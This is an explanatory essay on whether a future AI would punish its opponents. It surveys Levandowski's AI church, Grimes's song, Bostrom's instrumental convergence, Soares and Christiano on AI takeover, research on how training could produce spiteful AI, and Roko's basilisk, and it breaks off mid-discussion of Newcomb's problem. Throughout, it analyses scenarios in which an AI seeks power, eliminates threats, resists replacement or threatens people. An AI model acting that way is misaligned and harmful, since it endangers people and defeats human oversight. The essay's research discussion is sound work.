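# Would a future AI punish the people who opposed it?

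## What is claimed, and who has claimed it?

Some people say, jokingly or seriously, that a powerful artificial intelligence will one day punish those who opposed it. The plainest version is that artificial general intelligence will send people who opposed AI to labour camps. In milder versions, an AI rewards its friends, keeps uncooperative people as livestock, or holds a grudge against anyone who was rude to a chatbot. The idea appears in a church's manifesto, a pop singer's publicity and many jokes. No researcher or organisation appears to predict that AI will send its opponents to labour camps.

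### AGI, superintelligence and their opponents

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people. Some definitions are slightly stricter. In the introduction to Gregory Stock's *We're the best servants anyone could dream of!*, an extract from a 2026 book, the editors of Live Science also require that the system learn skills beyond its initial training. Superintelligence means AI that is far more capable than any human in nearly every field.

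Both words describe ability, not authority. An AGI that answered legal questions and wrote software for hire would fit the definition even if it commanded no police. So "AGI will send people to camps" includes a second prediction, that the system will come to rule or will serve somebody who does.

An opponent of AI adoption is someone who refuses to use AI, blocks its use at work or in public life, or campaigns to slow or stop its development. The novelist Nnedi Okorafor refuses to write with AI because discovery is part of writing, as she explained in Interview Magazine's *This Is A Bigger Deal Than Jesus* (2026). A school board that keeps chatbots out of its classrooms is blocking AI's use. Campaigners are the easiest to find. In October 2025 over 850 people, including the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, signed a public call to stop work on superintelligence, according to Ammon News' *Wozniak,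 Branson, and Hundreds Urge Global Ban on AI 'Superintelligence'*. A year later Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* quoted a member of the US Congress, Yassamin Ansari, who wanted to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence.

It is not clear exactly who belongs to this group. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the computer scientists who did most to make modern AI possible, also signed the 2025 call. Bengio's stated reason, printed in Fortune (2025), was that scientists must first work out how to design AI systems that cannot harm people. Whether that counts as opposition to AI depends on who is judging.

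### Who would do the punishing, and why

People who make the claim may have any of three punishers in mind. The first is an AI that would harm its old opponents out of vengeance. The second is an AI that would punish only because punishment is useful, either to frighten others or to keep opponents from interfering. The third is a government, company or faction that rules by means of AI and turns it on critics. Evidence about an AI punisher has to come from arguments about machine goals and from the behaviour of existing systems, while for human rulers there is a long record of what governments have done to dissidents.

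Four motives also need separating. Vengeance is harming someone because of a past wrong, whether or not the harm achieves anything further, as when a man secretly scratches the car of a neighbour who reported him to the council years ago. Deterrence is threatening or inflicting harm to change how people behave, as when a town fines drivers who park in front of the fire station. Incapacitation is removing someone's ability to interfere, as when a host takes a drunken guest's car keys. The host need not be angry. Spite is wanting to frustrate another's wishes for its own sake, at least under some conditions, as when a child who dislikes cake eats the last slice so that her brother can't have it.

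A labour camp could serve any of these motives, so its existence would not reveal which one the ruler had. The point at which the punishment stopped would reveal more. A ruler that only wants to incapacitate its opponents has no use for a camp once they cannot threaten it, and a superintelligence might reach that point very early. Deterrence works only on people who know about the penalty and could still change course, so a ruler that fears no future rebels has nobody left to deter. Only vengeance and spite give a reason to go on hurting people who are already helpless, and spite can be directed at people who did nothing wrong.

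Punishment singles people out for what they did, and much of what people fear from AI would not do that. Stock does not personally expect a doomsday, but allows that within 200 years humans might look like ants to superintelligences, which could dispose of them without meaning to, much as people destroy a hornets' nest. AI's supporters would then die along with its opponents.

### Four conditions

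Any prediction that people will be punished for opposing AI depends on the punisher having the power to do it, a record of who opposed AI, a motive, and a reason to choose punishment over easier options.

Power here means the practical ability to find people, seize them, hold them and force them to work. A government already has most of this power, but an AI would have to acquire it or persuade people to use their power on its behalf.

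Hundreds of campaigners have signed public statements, so their opposition looks easy to record. Less public opponents would be harder to identify. Someone who quietly declines to use AI at work leaves little trace, and may look the same from the outside as someone who has never had occasion to try it. The punisher would also have to decide what counts as opposition, such as whether Bengio's signature outweighs his decades of research that helped to build the technology. A ruler that didn't care about mistakes could skip that decision, but its camps would then hold a fairly random selection of people and be less effective at deterring opposition.

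A motive for punishment has to be strong enough to last after the agent has won. Many agents have a reason to fight those who obstruct them, but fewer have a reason to keep hurting them after winning, for the reasons of timing given above.

People who tell the story tend to leave out the last condition, the comparison with easier alternatives. In *Morning Musings on AI Superintelligence* (September 2026), Oliver Kornetzke commented on the related fear that a superintelligence would exterminate humanity. He assumed the worst case, a system that has goals incompatible with ours and sees us as a threat, and then listed what else it could do: negotiate, manipulate people, deter them, isolate itself, or make itself indispensable. The list also counts against labour camps, except that punishing a few opponents in public is one way to deter the rest. So the argument shows that a superintelligence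 would have other options, but not whether it would ever choose punishment over them. Stock's argument is more specific to forced labour. As the extract's headline puts it, a superintelligence has no need to enslave people who are already bowing to it.

Because the prediction needs all four conditions, its probability is the product of four chances: that the punisher has the power, that it has a record given that power, that it has a motive given both, and that it then picks this penalty over the alternatives. If each chance is one half, the product is one in sixteen, or about 6 per cent. If each is 80 per cent, the product is about 41 per cent. Nobody has measured any of these chances, so the figures only illustrate how several fairly likely steps can be unlikely to all happen. The chances also differ between punishers, and a dictator with a police force and a file on every citizen already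 nearly meets the first two conditions.

### A church that planned to keep a record

The most elaborate statement from a named person comes from Anthony Levandowski, an engineer who helped found Google's self-driving car project. In 2015 he registered a church in California, Way of the Future, to promote the worship of a "Godhead" based on AI. The church did nothing visible until 2017, when it published a one-page manifesto presenting itself as a way to transfer control of the planet peacefully from people to people and machines together. Eternity News' *One robot to rule us all* quotes the manifesto's line that "it may be important for machines to see who is friendly to their cause". Under the manifesto's plan, the church would keep track of who had done what to help the transition, and for how long.

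That is an actual proposal for the second condition, a record. The register would list helpers, so opponents would show up only by their absence. The manifesto sets out no penalty, and its tone is mostly warm, with a hope that the machines will treat humanity as a beloved elder. The more threatening language comes from an interview with the magazine *Wired* the same year, in which Levandowski compared humanity's future to the ways people treat animals and asked, "Do you want to be a pet or livestock?" The question is about humanity as a whole, but beside a register of individual helpers it begins to sound like a choice that each person makes and will answer for. The anthropologist Webb Keane heard it that way. In The Revealer's *The Churches of Artificial Intelligence*, Keane found it troubling both that Levandowski had hinted at consequences for those who opposed the church and that he had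 cast himself as the AI god's messenger.

It is unclear how seriously Levandowski meant it. Eternity News judged that he was "apparently not joking". EnterpriseAM later wrote in a profile that he hopes to be in the AI's good graces, because he believes people will not control how it evolves and can only make themselves endearing to it. The timing gives some reason to doubt his sincerity. In 2017 Google was suing Uber, Levandowski's new employer, over files Google accused him of taking. According to The Revealer, Uber threatened on 16 May to fire him if he did not cooperate in the case, and he drafted the church's bylaws the next day. He later pleaded guilty to stealing trade secrets and received a presidential pardon. Keane thought that only Levandowski could say what the church was for, and that a public figure may start out sincere and become manipulative, or the reverse.

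Levandowski's church had little success. According to Axios' *Anthony Levandowski's Church of AI has shut down* (2021), state and federal records show that it dissolved at the end of 2020. It gave its remaining money, about $175,000, to a civil rights fund. Levandowski revived it in late 2023. Religion Watch's *On/File* repeated a report that it had drawn a "couple thousand people", a figure that comes from Levandowski himself. The Revealer looked for these people and found a Reddit group with 342 members. Its moderator declined an interview, saying "it tells me not to speak to the press", and added that "it" did not mean a press team.

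Greg Epstein, a humanist chaplain at Harvard and MIT, suggests in *Silicon Valley’s Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion* that Way of the Future may have been the most formal attempt to build a community of belief around fear of an all-powerful artificial god. He gives more weight to Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment in which a future AI tortures people who imagined it and did not help to create it. LessWrong's *Roko’s basilisk* dates the thought experiment to 2010. Epstein concedes that many who entertain such scenarios may be joking, but he thinks that some intelligent and influential people really believe vengeful gods are coming.

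### A song and some jokes

In November 2018 the Canadian musician Grimes released "We Appreciate Power". Business Insider printed the press release from her record label, 4AD, which said that anyone who listened to the song would show their support to future "General AI overlords", who would then "be less likely to delete your offspring". This short example contains the whole claim, in which a powerful AI has a record of who supported it and penalizes people who merely failed to show support.

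The label also said that Grimes wrote the song from the perspective of a fictional girl group that makes propaganda for AI, inspired by the North Korean band Moranbong. The threat is therefore made by fictional propagandists, which makes it poor evidence of what Grimes expected. One lyric is "AI will reward us when it reigns". TIME noted that some fans thought she was being flippant, but the magazine itself thought she had since "doubled down" in her devotion to AI overlords.

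Her later statements don't place her clearly among AI's supporters or its opponents. In 2023 she signed a statement by the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, according to Uproxx's *AI Enthusiast Grimes Acknowledges That Artificial Intelligance Poses A ‘Risk Of Extinction’*. In the Interview Magazine conversation of March 2026 she objected to people who talk of building gods, because they give up their own pride and responsibility for what they make. She still hoped for "good relations with AI", but because AI might use human DNA to bring people back after an extinction. She did not mention a penalty for anyone who had opposed it.

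In June 2026, AI researchers also joked with one another about staying on the good side of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. A joke like this shows that the idea is familiar to people in the field, but not that those who tell it expect it to happen.

The same humour also appears outside the field. In *AI revenge*, a comic column in the Washington Examiner, the writer worries less that AI will replace us than that it "will remember us. Perfectly", without context or irony. The writer explains any future politeness to household devices as self-preservation. The offence here is swearing at a chatbot rather than opposing AI, and the feared punishment is that ChatGPT becomes unhelpful.

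### Where the labour camps come from

Levandowski, Grimes's label and the columnist don't mention camps. Camps come up instead in anonymous posts on internet forums, where the jailers are usually human. The opening post of the thread *I think when AGI comes out, everything will start* addresses readers as "thought criminals" and asks whether they are ready. One commenter in the thread thinks AGI is decades away and expects people to turn today's language models into weapons long before then. When AGI does arrive, the commenter expects its human "slave masters" to strike first, overreacting to the first signs of individuality, and the conflict to end in bloodshed.

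Another anonymous poster warns of a "digital concentration camp" in which citizens with a low loyalty score cannot buy bread and the authorities use everything they ever wrote online against them. The poster thinks AGI would make this system impossible to resist. People would be punished for disloyalty to the government much more than for opposing AI. A state that could stop people from buying bread would also have little need for physical camps. Someone replied that the scenario was fantasy. Elsewhere, a commenter expects people to build a final filter that selects who is good enough for utopia, which again makes humans the judges.

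Marshall Brain's story *Manna* describes a similar scenario, in which automation puts most Americans out of work and the government houses them in vast, cheap dormitories. The residents are there because they are poor, regardless of whether they welcomed or fought the machines.

The labour-camp claim therefore seems to combine two separate ideas. The grudge against opponents comes from stories about an AI that remembers its friends, and the camps come from fears about governments armed with AI. Someone may have made the combined claim earlier and more seriously, since anonymous remarks are hard to trace. But anyone who defends it has to explain why an AI with the power to rule would want what the camps provide, and fears about human rulers don't explain that.

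## Would a superintelligence want revenge?

A superintelligence would have little practical reason to take revenge on the people who opposed it. It might want revenge anyway, if its training had given it a desire to punish. Nobody knows how likely training is to produce that desire, and much of the disagreement about vengeful AI is about this likelihood.

### Why people take revenge

Revenge takes effort, exposes the avenger to injury, and doesn't undo the original harm. Yet the desire for it plays a part in 10 to 20 per cent of homicides worldwide, as the psychologists McCullough, Kurzban and Tabak reported in *Cognitive systems for revenge and forgiveness* (2013). They argue that the desire evolved because it protected the people who had it.

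Suppose a thief takes something worth 2 units to him and 1 to his neighbour. If the neighbour does nothing, the thief comes out ahead and has a reason to come back. If the neighbour retaliates with harm worth 3, the thief ends up worse off than if he hadn't stolen. The retaliation protects the neighbour only if the thief expects the same next time. He has to become more careful, but he doesn't have to like or respect the neighbour any more than before.

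Onlookers learn the same lesson, so a reputation for hitting back can protect someone from people who have never tried to harm them. That would have mattered most in small groups without police or courts. It may also explain why people are touchier in front of an audience. An argument between two men in the street is twice as likely to turn violent when a third person is present. A 1977 laboratory experiment found the deterrent effect directly. Students who had received an insulting review of an essay could give the reviewer what they believed were electric shocks. Those who expected to swap places with the reviewer afterwards chose weaker shocks.

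But people want revenge even when it does them no good. Drivers retaliate against strangers they will never meet again. In an experiment by the economists Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter, players paid to punish freeloaders in their group, even though the experimenters reshuffled the groups after every round so that no punisher would benefit from a freeloader's improved behaviour. Fehr and Gächter called this altruism because later groups gained from it. McCullough and colleagues think it is more plausibly a misfire of a system that evolved for repeated dealings with the same few people and still operates among strangers.

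So an AI might have no use for revenge and still want it. Whether revenge would be useful is easier to judge. On the evolutionary account, revenge is useful when other people can hurt the avenger, when the avenger will deal with them or with onlookers again, when those people can learn from the punishment, and when the avenger has no better protection. A superintelligence that no human can threaten does not meet the first condition. It might deal with people for centuries, and they could certainly learn from being punished, but there would be no attacks for punishment to deter. It would also have better protection than a reputation for revenge. Individual revenge tends to become less common in human societies once courts and police take over the job of protecting people, and a superintelligence could do its own policing.

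Revenge can also discourage people from withholding help, so it would be more useful to an AI that still depended on human cooperation. It might also be more useful to an AI that had rival AIs and wanted them to know that it retaliates. But hurting helpless humans would be a poor way to show them, because it wouldn't prove that the AI could hurt a strong opponent.

Great power makes revenge pointless, but it also makes it less risky. Physically stronger men are more prone to anger, and McCullough and colleagues suggest this is because weak avengers are more likely to face retaliation. A superintelligence would not have to fear retaliation, so if it had even a faint desire for revenge, it would lack the usual reasons for restraint.

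### The argument for indifference

Most writers who take the dangers of superintelligence seriously expect it to be indifferent to people rather than hostile. *The Singularity Controversy* (Eden, 2016), a report for policymakers, found that nearly all scientifically informed accounts reject the malevolent robots of film. The argument for this view has three premises.

Intelligence does not determine goals. Bostrom (2012) called this the orthogonality thesis in *The Superintelligent Will*. It holds that, in principle, a mind could be very clever or very dim and still have almost any final goal, meaning something it wants for its own sake. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, which is equally useful for silly and noble ends. A superintelligence could devote itself to counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. Bostrom writes that an alien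 species that had evolved in groups might well resent freeloaders and worry about its reputation, but an artificial mind need not care about either.

If any goal can go with any level of intelligence, an AI clever enough to rule the world need not have pride that critics could wound. That removes one common reason to expect revenge, but it doesn't make revenge unlikely. The same premise allows for a superintelligence whose goal is revenge, so nobody can count on one being too wise to hold a grudge.

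The next premise, instrumental convergence, is that some means are useful for almost any end. Bostrom lists staying in existence, keeping one's goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring resources. An AI that wanted only to calculate the digits of pi would still want more computers and the electricity to run them. It would also have a reason to eliminate potential threats, because it couldn't keep calculating if it were dismantled. Researchers can therefore predict that an AI may seek power without knowing its final goal.

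Harming people for their past opinions is not on that list, and the last premise is that it serves almost no goal. Punishing someone for signing a petition in 2025 can't undo the signature. It also produces no computers, electricity or digits of pi, and it uses effort that could have gone into getting them. There are two exceptions. The AI's goals might themselves include punishment, or the punishment might be an incentive set in advance, which would have to influence people before the AI could carry it out.

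Together the premises make a good case that an AI whose goals had nothing to do with people would not seek revenge. The case is weaker for an AI whose goals came from people. Bostrom thought in 2012 that simple goals would be easier to build into a machine than human-like ones, but developers have since produced the most capable AI systems by training them on vast amounts of human writing. Bostrom did allow that an AI copied from a human brain might inherit human motives. Language models aren't copied brains, but the sand-counting AI is no longer an obvious guide to how they would behave either.

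Steven Byrnes (2026), in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (artificial superintelligence), says an AI could do impressive things either by searching for whatever actions achieve its goal or by imitating skilled people. He expects an AI that searches to be ruthless unless somebody invents a way to prevent it. It would lie and steal when that helped, without caring who lived or died. If told that human happiness is good, it might drug people by force. Byrnes worries less about an AI that imitates people, since most people aren't ruthless, but he doubts that imitation alone can lead to superintelligence.

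The imitator is the one to worry about when it comes to revenge, because it might have picked up human resentments even if it treats most people decently. The ruthless searcher might kill its critics along with everyone else, but it would have no grudge against them. Real systems will probably combine the two. A commenter on Byrnes's essay pointed out that developers rely more and more on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for results, on top of the imitation it starts from.

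### Why indifference can still kill

An AI that felt nothing about humanity might still destroy it. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, the AI safety researcher Nate Soares gives two main reasons. One is resources. Living things contain energy that an AI could use, and even if it preferred solar energy, enclosing the sun to collect its light would freeze the Earth. The other is that people who have built one superintelligence could build another, which might be a serious competitor. Soares thinks killing everyone would be easier than watching them all closely enough to prevent them from building it.

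None of this requires dislike, as with Stock's hornets' nest. As Eden points out, hunters drove the sea mink to extinction without intending to. The number of horses also fell dramatically after cars were invented.

Paul Christiano, another safety researcher, replied under Soares's post that an AI would gain so little from killing humanity that even a tiny preference for or against human survival would decide what happened. He guessed that it would gain somewhere between a billionth and a trillionth more resources, and that keeping the Earth habitable would delay its expansion by about a month. Christiano still thought that billions of deaths were about as likely as not if AI took over, mostly because of wars between AI systems or violence during the takeover. He also listed the possibility that AIs "may just not like humans very much". Soares was less hopeful about tiny preferences because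 he thinks that making an AI care about people even slightly is almost as hard as solving the whole problem of giving it the right goals. He also thinks that an AI that cared about something roughly human might replace people with an imitation it liked better.

Christiano's guess weakens the argument that a superintelligence would not bother with revenge. If keeping all of humanity alive would take a trillionth of the AI's resources, tormenting a few thousand critics would take far less. The resources needed would not deter an AI with even the slightest wish to do it. To rule out revenge, one therefore has to show that the AI would have no ill will, or that something else in it would outweigh the ill will. The three premises do not show either for an AI trained on human writing.

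If an AI really is indifferent, a person matters to it only because of what they can still do. A novelist who once wrote an essay against AI can do very little. An official who can cut the power to a data centre is a threat, and so is an engineer who knows how to sabotage one. The AI would have a reason to stop the official and the engineer, and their past statements would matter only as evidence of what they might do next.

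The people best able to build a rival superintelligence are AI researchers, chip designers and the investors who pay them. Campaigners for a ban on superintelligence are trying to prevent such a rival. So if Soares is right about the threat, an indifferent AI that had already won would have more reason to lock up AI's enthusiasts than its opponents. But it might not need to lock up either group. One commenter on his post argued that an AI could assign several superintelligent guards to every person, using little energy compared with what it takes to keep the person alive.

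Active opponents would be in more danger while the outcome was still uncertain. Christiano thought that a weaker AI might threaten people to get them to back down, and carry out its threats. The threats would be meant to deter people who were resisting at the time.

### How training could produce a vengeful AI

Eden dismisses hostile AI on the grounds that human traits would not appear spontaneously in a machine. That is a fair objection to films in which a computer suddenly becomes angry, but it does not apply to traits that training selects for, even unintentionally.

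*Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) describes four ways an AI might become spiteful, and counts vengefulness as one form of spite. The paper comes from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies how conflict involving AI could cause great harm.

Spite can be useful as a commitment. Suppose developers train AI agents by having them bargain with one another, and one agent would rather wreck a deal than accept a small share. It loses money whenever it wrecks a deal, but if the other agents know it will do this, they will offer it more, and over many rounds it may earn more than a reasonable agent would. Training that rewards earnings will then favour the spiteful agent. This is close to the evolutionary explanation of human revenge, which also requires that others notice the spite and adjust their behaviour.

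Spite can also be a direct way to win. Suppose developers keep whichever agent finishes with the highest score, and one agent has 10 points while its rival has 12. If the agent makes a move that loses it 1 point and its rival 5, it wins 9 to 7, even though it lowered its own score. If the developers had judged each agent by its own total, the same move would have been a mistake.

Third, an AI could learn to want revenge by imitation. If it learns from a person who often retaliates even when there is nothing to gain, a desire to retaliate is a simple way for it to match that person's behavior.

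Finally, training could go wrong in some other way and produce more spite than it rewarded. Human vengeance may be an example. Macé and colleagues cite a review which found that people do not consciously consider deterrence when they decide how to take revenge, and sometimes choose revenge that would not deter anyone. For AI, they describe a strategy called grim trigger, in which a player cooperates until the other player cheats once and then punishes forever. If every agent in training follows this strategy, nobody cheats, so the endless punishment never happens and training cannot correct it. The punishment would first appear when somebody cheated after training. An AI might also find "punish cheaters" easier to learn than "punish cheaters when it would do some good".

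These mechanisms are plausible, but the report does not show any of them producing a vengeful AI. According to the report, it is very unclear how a misaligned AI's goals would depend on its training. Early habits might become lasting goals, in which case a little competitive training at the start could matter a great deal. Or the early stages might have no lasting effect, and only the overall training objective and the kinds of solution the model finds easiest to learn would matter.

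The mechanisms also don't explain why an AI would punish people for opposing it. The wrongdoer in a bargaining game is a player who cheated, so an AI that learned vengefulness from such games would go after people who had broken agreements with it. Someone who refuses to use chatbots has not made any. To punish its critics, the AI would have to treat opposition itself as a wrong. It could learn to do so, but this extra requirement makes punishment of critics less likely than vengefulness in general.

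If an AI did come to want revenge, people probably could not talk it out of it. Bostrom lists keeping one's goals unchanged as a useful means of achieving them, and this applies to bad goals too. An AI that wants revenge has a reason to keep wanting it, because otherwise the revenge may never happen.

### What an AI might learn from people

People have written plenty in favour of vengeance. According to McCullough and colleagues, about 90 per cent of the 186 societies in one survey either practised blood feuds or personal vengeance or had outlawed them in favour of formal justice. Some religions have taught that sinners deserve eternal torment, which Macé and colleagues mention as an extreme case of retribution. An AI that learns to predict what people write has to learn how they reason about who deserves to suffer, and it could come to reason that way itself.

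It would also learn about mercy and the freedom to hold unpopular opinions, because people write about those too. McCullough and colleagues argue that forgiveness evolved alongside revenge, because someone who avenged every injury would lose valuable relationships. People also resent deliberate harm more than accidents, since only deliberate harm shows how little the other person cares about them. An AI with a similar moral sense would want to know why someone had opposed it, and it would have little reason to resent Bengio, whose objection was about safety. So a vengeful AI is easier to imagine if it was trained on human writing than if it resembles Bostrom's sand-counter, but AI's critics still wouldn't be its natural targets.

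A desire for revenge could also come from the people who oversee training. They judge a model's answers, and training pushes the model towards the answers they approve of. If they like to see rule-breakers treated harshly, the model may learn to value harshness for its own sake, or it may learn only that these people want it. If the overseers then changed their minds, a model that valued harshness for its own sake would keep punishing people, while a merely obedient one would stop, because the desire for revenge was the overseers' rather than its own.

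Macé and colleagues suggest some inexpensive precautions, such as filtering vengeful examples out of the training data and telling human demonstrators which kinds of behaviour to avoid. But developers may want an AI to punish sometimes, because one that never did would be easy to exploit. A developer who watches an AI punish a cheater can't easily tell whether it is protecting itself sensibly or enjoying a grudge, and Macé and colleagues say that good tests for telling these apart don't exist yet. Experiments can show what current models do when someone stands in their way, but the motive is harder to observe.

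### Retaliation for mistreatment

An AI might also have a real grievance. *AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions* (Fernandez, Kyosovska and colleagues, 2024) considers what could happen if AI systems became conscious, meaning that they had experiences of their own and could perhaps suffer. It sorts possible futures into four kinds, by whether AI is conscious and whether society believes it is. Fernandez and colleagues think the worst is the one in which AI is conscious and people do not believe it. People would go on using AI systems as tools, perhaps in painful experiments, and no law would protect the systems. The researchers think the AIs might then retaliate, even to the point of armed conflict. The same could happen if people knew that AI was conscious and mistreated it anyway, as they do with farm animals.

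The paper raises the possibility that conscious AIs would understand morality better and so have goals closer to human ones. That would make them less likely to harm people in pursuit of alien goals, but they might still retaliate. This seems right, since even a decent person can resent abuse.

Fernandez and colleagues describe retaliation as a possibility and don't estimate how likely it is. Suffering gives a being a strong reason to make the suffering stop. A mistreated AI might fight to escape and then have no wish to harm its former captors. To go on harming people after it was safe, it would also need a desire for vengeance. But Fernandez and colleagues may be too restrictive in limiting retaliation to conscious AI, because the training mechanisms that Macé and colleagues describe don't require feelings. An AI that had learned from human stories how a slave revolt goes might act one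 out without having suffered.

The likely targets of revenge would be people who had mistreated AI, such as developers who ran cruel experiments and users who enjoyed tormenting chatbots. Refusing to use AI, or campaigning to keep it out of schools, does not mistreat it. People who fought against legal protection for conscious AIs would have more to worry about. But Fernandez and colleagues recommend that nobody deliberately build conscious AI, in large part to prevent it from suffering. An AI that wanted revenge for its mistreatment would be mistaken to punish them for trying to prevent such suffering.

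### Is revenge a human-centred idea?

Van Belle's *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development* (2026) asks how a sentient superintelligence might judge humanity. In an appendix, Van Belle considers the worst things it might do to people and finds no strong reason to expect any of them. Van Belle discusses punishment in one sentence, calling it "a very human-centric way of thinking" because punishment and revenge do not really achieve anything on their own.

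The argument that a superintelligence wouldn't want revenge because revenge is pointless assumes its conclusion. Someone who wants the offender to suffer gets what they want from revenge, even if it has no further benefit. Whether a superintelligence would have that desire is the question in dispute. Many humans want revenge even though they know it won't bring back what they lost.

The rest of the paper makes the dismissal harder to defend. Van Belle assumes that a sentient superintelligence will hold moral beliefs and act on them, and lists justice among the qualities that might grow stronger as a mind becomes more conscious. A being with a strong sense of justice might well believe that some people deserve punishment. Van Belle also expects it to judge individuals separately from humanity as a whole, which a punisher would need to do. Finally, Van Belle allows for "evil" superintelligences,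 some perhaps more malicious than people can imagine.

Van Belle even includes an illustrative scorecard that grades humanity on how well it has helped to bring about sentient superintelligence. Humanity gets its highest mark for financial investment and poor marks for the purposes that AI systems serve. Like the register that Levandowski's church planned to keep, the scorecard gives credit for helping and sets no penalty for opposing. Critics who campaign for stricter rules might even improve humanity's score, because the criteria include the governance of AI and its use for war and fake news. Van Belle says there is no empirical evidence for the moral principles behind the scorecard.

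One of those principles supports a better argument against revenge than the one in the appendix. A superintelligence may expect a greater one to replace it eventually, and may treat humans as it hopes its successor will treat it. If it wants to keep its own goals, it has a reason to resist replacement, as some people now resist being overtaken by AI. A rule that those who opposed their successors deserve punishment would then apply to the superintelligence too. This argument would restrain only an AI that expected a successor and thought its own conduct would influence the successor's. Van Belle nevertheless gives the principle a high confidence rating.

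The claim that revenge is human-centred could also mean that humans desire it because they evolved as vulnerable animals who had to live with one another. A superintelligence would not have that history. This is a much better argument, and it would be nearly decisive for an AI that people had not shaped. But Van Belle concludes that people are creating superintelligence in their own image, and is unsure whether it will be able to transcend its "flawed human roots". If people do create it in their own image, then revenge being a human idea is a reason to think that an AI might pick it up.

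## Would a future AI punish people in order to influence them beforehand?

If people today expect a future AI to hurt everyone who failed to help build it, some of them may help, and the AI may arrive sooner. This is an acausal threat, meaning that the AI cannot yet affect the people it threatens, so the threat works only if they predict it. It would give an AI a reason other than revenge to punish people. That reason looks weak, though, because people would have to predict the AI far better than they can now, and the AI would gain nothing by threatening anyone who refuses to give in.

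### What Roko posted

The best-known acausal threat is Roko's basilisk. Its author, Roko Mijic, wrote often for LessWrong, a forum on rationality and AI that the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky had founded the year before Roko proposed the basilisk. Roko was also an intern at Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute, which hoped to create a "friendly" superintelligence, one that preserves human values. Yudkowsky had proposed that such an AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more and thought more clearly.

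On 23 July 2010 Roko posted an essay called "Solutions to the Altruist's burden: the Quantum Billionaire Trick". He suggested that a friendly AI might have committed itself to punishing people who had known about threats to humanity's survival and had not given all their spare income to reduce them. Donors who foresaw this would give more, which would make a good future more likely.

People who had never heard of the problem would enjoy the good future, while people who had donated, but not enough, might find it a living hell. Roko guessed that this could be the less generous half of donors. Thinking about the threat would put people in more danger, because a threat can influence only those who think about it. This is why the idea was later named after the basilisk, a mythical reptile that kills with a glance.

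Roko also suggested a way to avoid punishment. On one interpretation of quantum mechanics, everything that can happen does happen in some branch of reality. A person could therefore buy a lottery ticket, firmly resolve to give any winnings to AI research, and count on some version of himself to win and donate the money. When a commenter asked whether he was really doing this, Roko answered "sure".

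Roko meant the post as an objection to the institute's plan, though people often retell it as an attempt to frighten readers into donating. He wanted the design changed so that the AI could not use threats against people who were trying to reduce the risks. When another member remarked that the prospect of torture was more likely to bring a mob with pitchforks to the institute's gates than to bring in more money, Roko replied that he was on the side of the mob.

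### The ban and what came after

Yudkowsky called Roko an idiot and told him, in capital letters, not to think in detail about superintelligences that might blackmail him, because enough detail would give them a motive. Within four hours, Yudkowsky had deleted the post and all the discussion under it. He then banned the subject, and the ban lasted until October 2015.

Most of the forum's members did not believe the argument, though many outsiders concluded that they did. Commenters rejected it at the time, mainly because an AI that already exists gains nothing by torturing people over decisions they have already made. The deletion removed these rebuttals along with the post, so people who looked later found the ban but no sign of disagreement. In a 2016 survey of LessWrong readers, 79 per cent of about 1,600 respondents said they had never felt any anxiety about the basilisk. The respondents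 were self-selected, and the question was about worry rather than belief, but a community that accepted the argument would presumably have worried more.

Yudkowsky later called the deletion "a huge mistake". He said he had never thought Roko's version was right, but he feared that some unknown variant might work and saw no benefit to readers in finding out. An explanation given years later warrants some suspicion, but this one fits the angry comment he wrote on the day, in which he already doubted that anybody knew enough about a future AI to give it a motive.

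Roko deleted everything he had written on LessWrong and left. When he came back briefly a few months later, he said he wished he had never learned about any of these ideas, and put the chance of the harm he feared at something like 1 in 500. By 2020 he was comparing the basilisk to Pascal's wager and thought both failed because there are many possible gods. Shapira summarizes Roko's more recent views in the introduction to a later debate with him, *Alignment is EASY and Roko's Basilisk is GOOD?!* According to this summary, Roko thinks it is easy to give an AI the right goals. He expects the fighting over who builds superintelligence to be very dangerous, but thinks humanity would be in even more danger without AI.

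### Why punish once it is too late?

The commenters' objection follows from causal decision theory, the standard academic account of rational choice. Someone who follows this theory picks the act that will cause the best results and treats everything the act cannot affect as fixed. By the time the AI exists, each person has either helped or not. Punishing those who didn't would use resources without changing what they did, so an AI that followed the theory would not punish them.

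That doesn't settle the matter, because causal decision theory has serious rivals. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) describes the kind of case that helped motivate them. Two copies of one program play a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player must cooperate or defect without talking to the other. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets nothing.

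A causal reasoner assumes that its copy will cooperate with some fixed probability *p*. Cooperating is worth 2*p* on average and defecting is worth 2*p* + 1, so it defects. Its copy reasons the same way, and both end up with 1. But identical programs with identical inputs must make the same choice. A program that took this into account would cooperate, because both copies get 2 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect.

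Soares and Fallenstein think cooperation is also prudent against an imperfect copy, one that will match your choice 90 per cent of the time. Cooperating is then worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 on average, and defecting is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2. In this game, cooperating has the higher average payoff whenever the chance of a match is above 75 per cent.

The copies in the example don't have to choose at the same time. One could run today and the other in a hundred years, and their choices would still match without any signal travelling back in time. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, compare this to two calculators on opposite sides of the world that give the same answer to the same sum.

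A prediction can serve the same purpose as the copy. In Newcomb's problem, a puzzle from the 1960s, a predictor who is right 99 per cent of the time fills two boxes before you choose. The first contains $1,000. The second contains $1,000,000 if she predicted that you would take only that box, and nothing otherwise. A causal reasoner takes both boxes, because the choice can't change what is in them, and gets $11,000 on average. Someone who takes only the second box gets $990,000 on average.

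In the basilisk, the future AI is the chooser and a person alive today is the predictor. The person "fills the box" by helping to create the AI if they predict that it will punish people who don't help. Unlike the chooser in the ordinary Newcomb's problem, the AI can already see who helped when it chooses, so a closer comparison is the version in which the second box is transparent.

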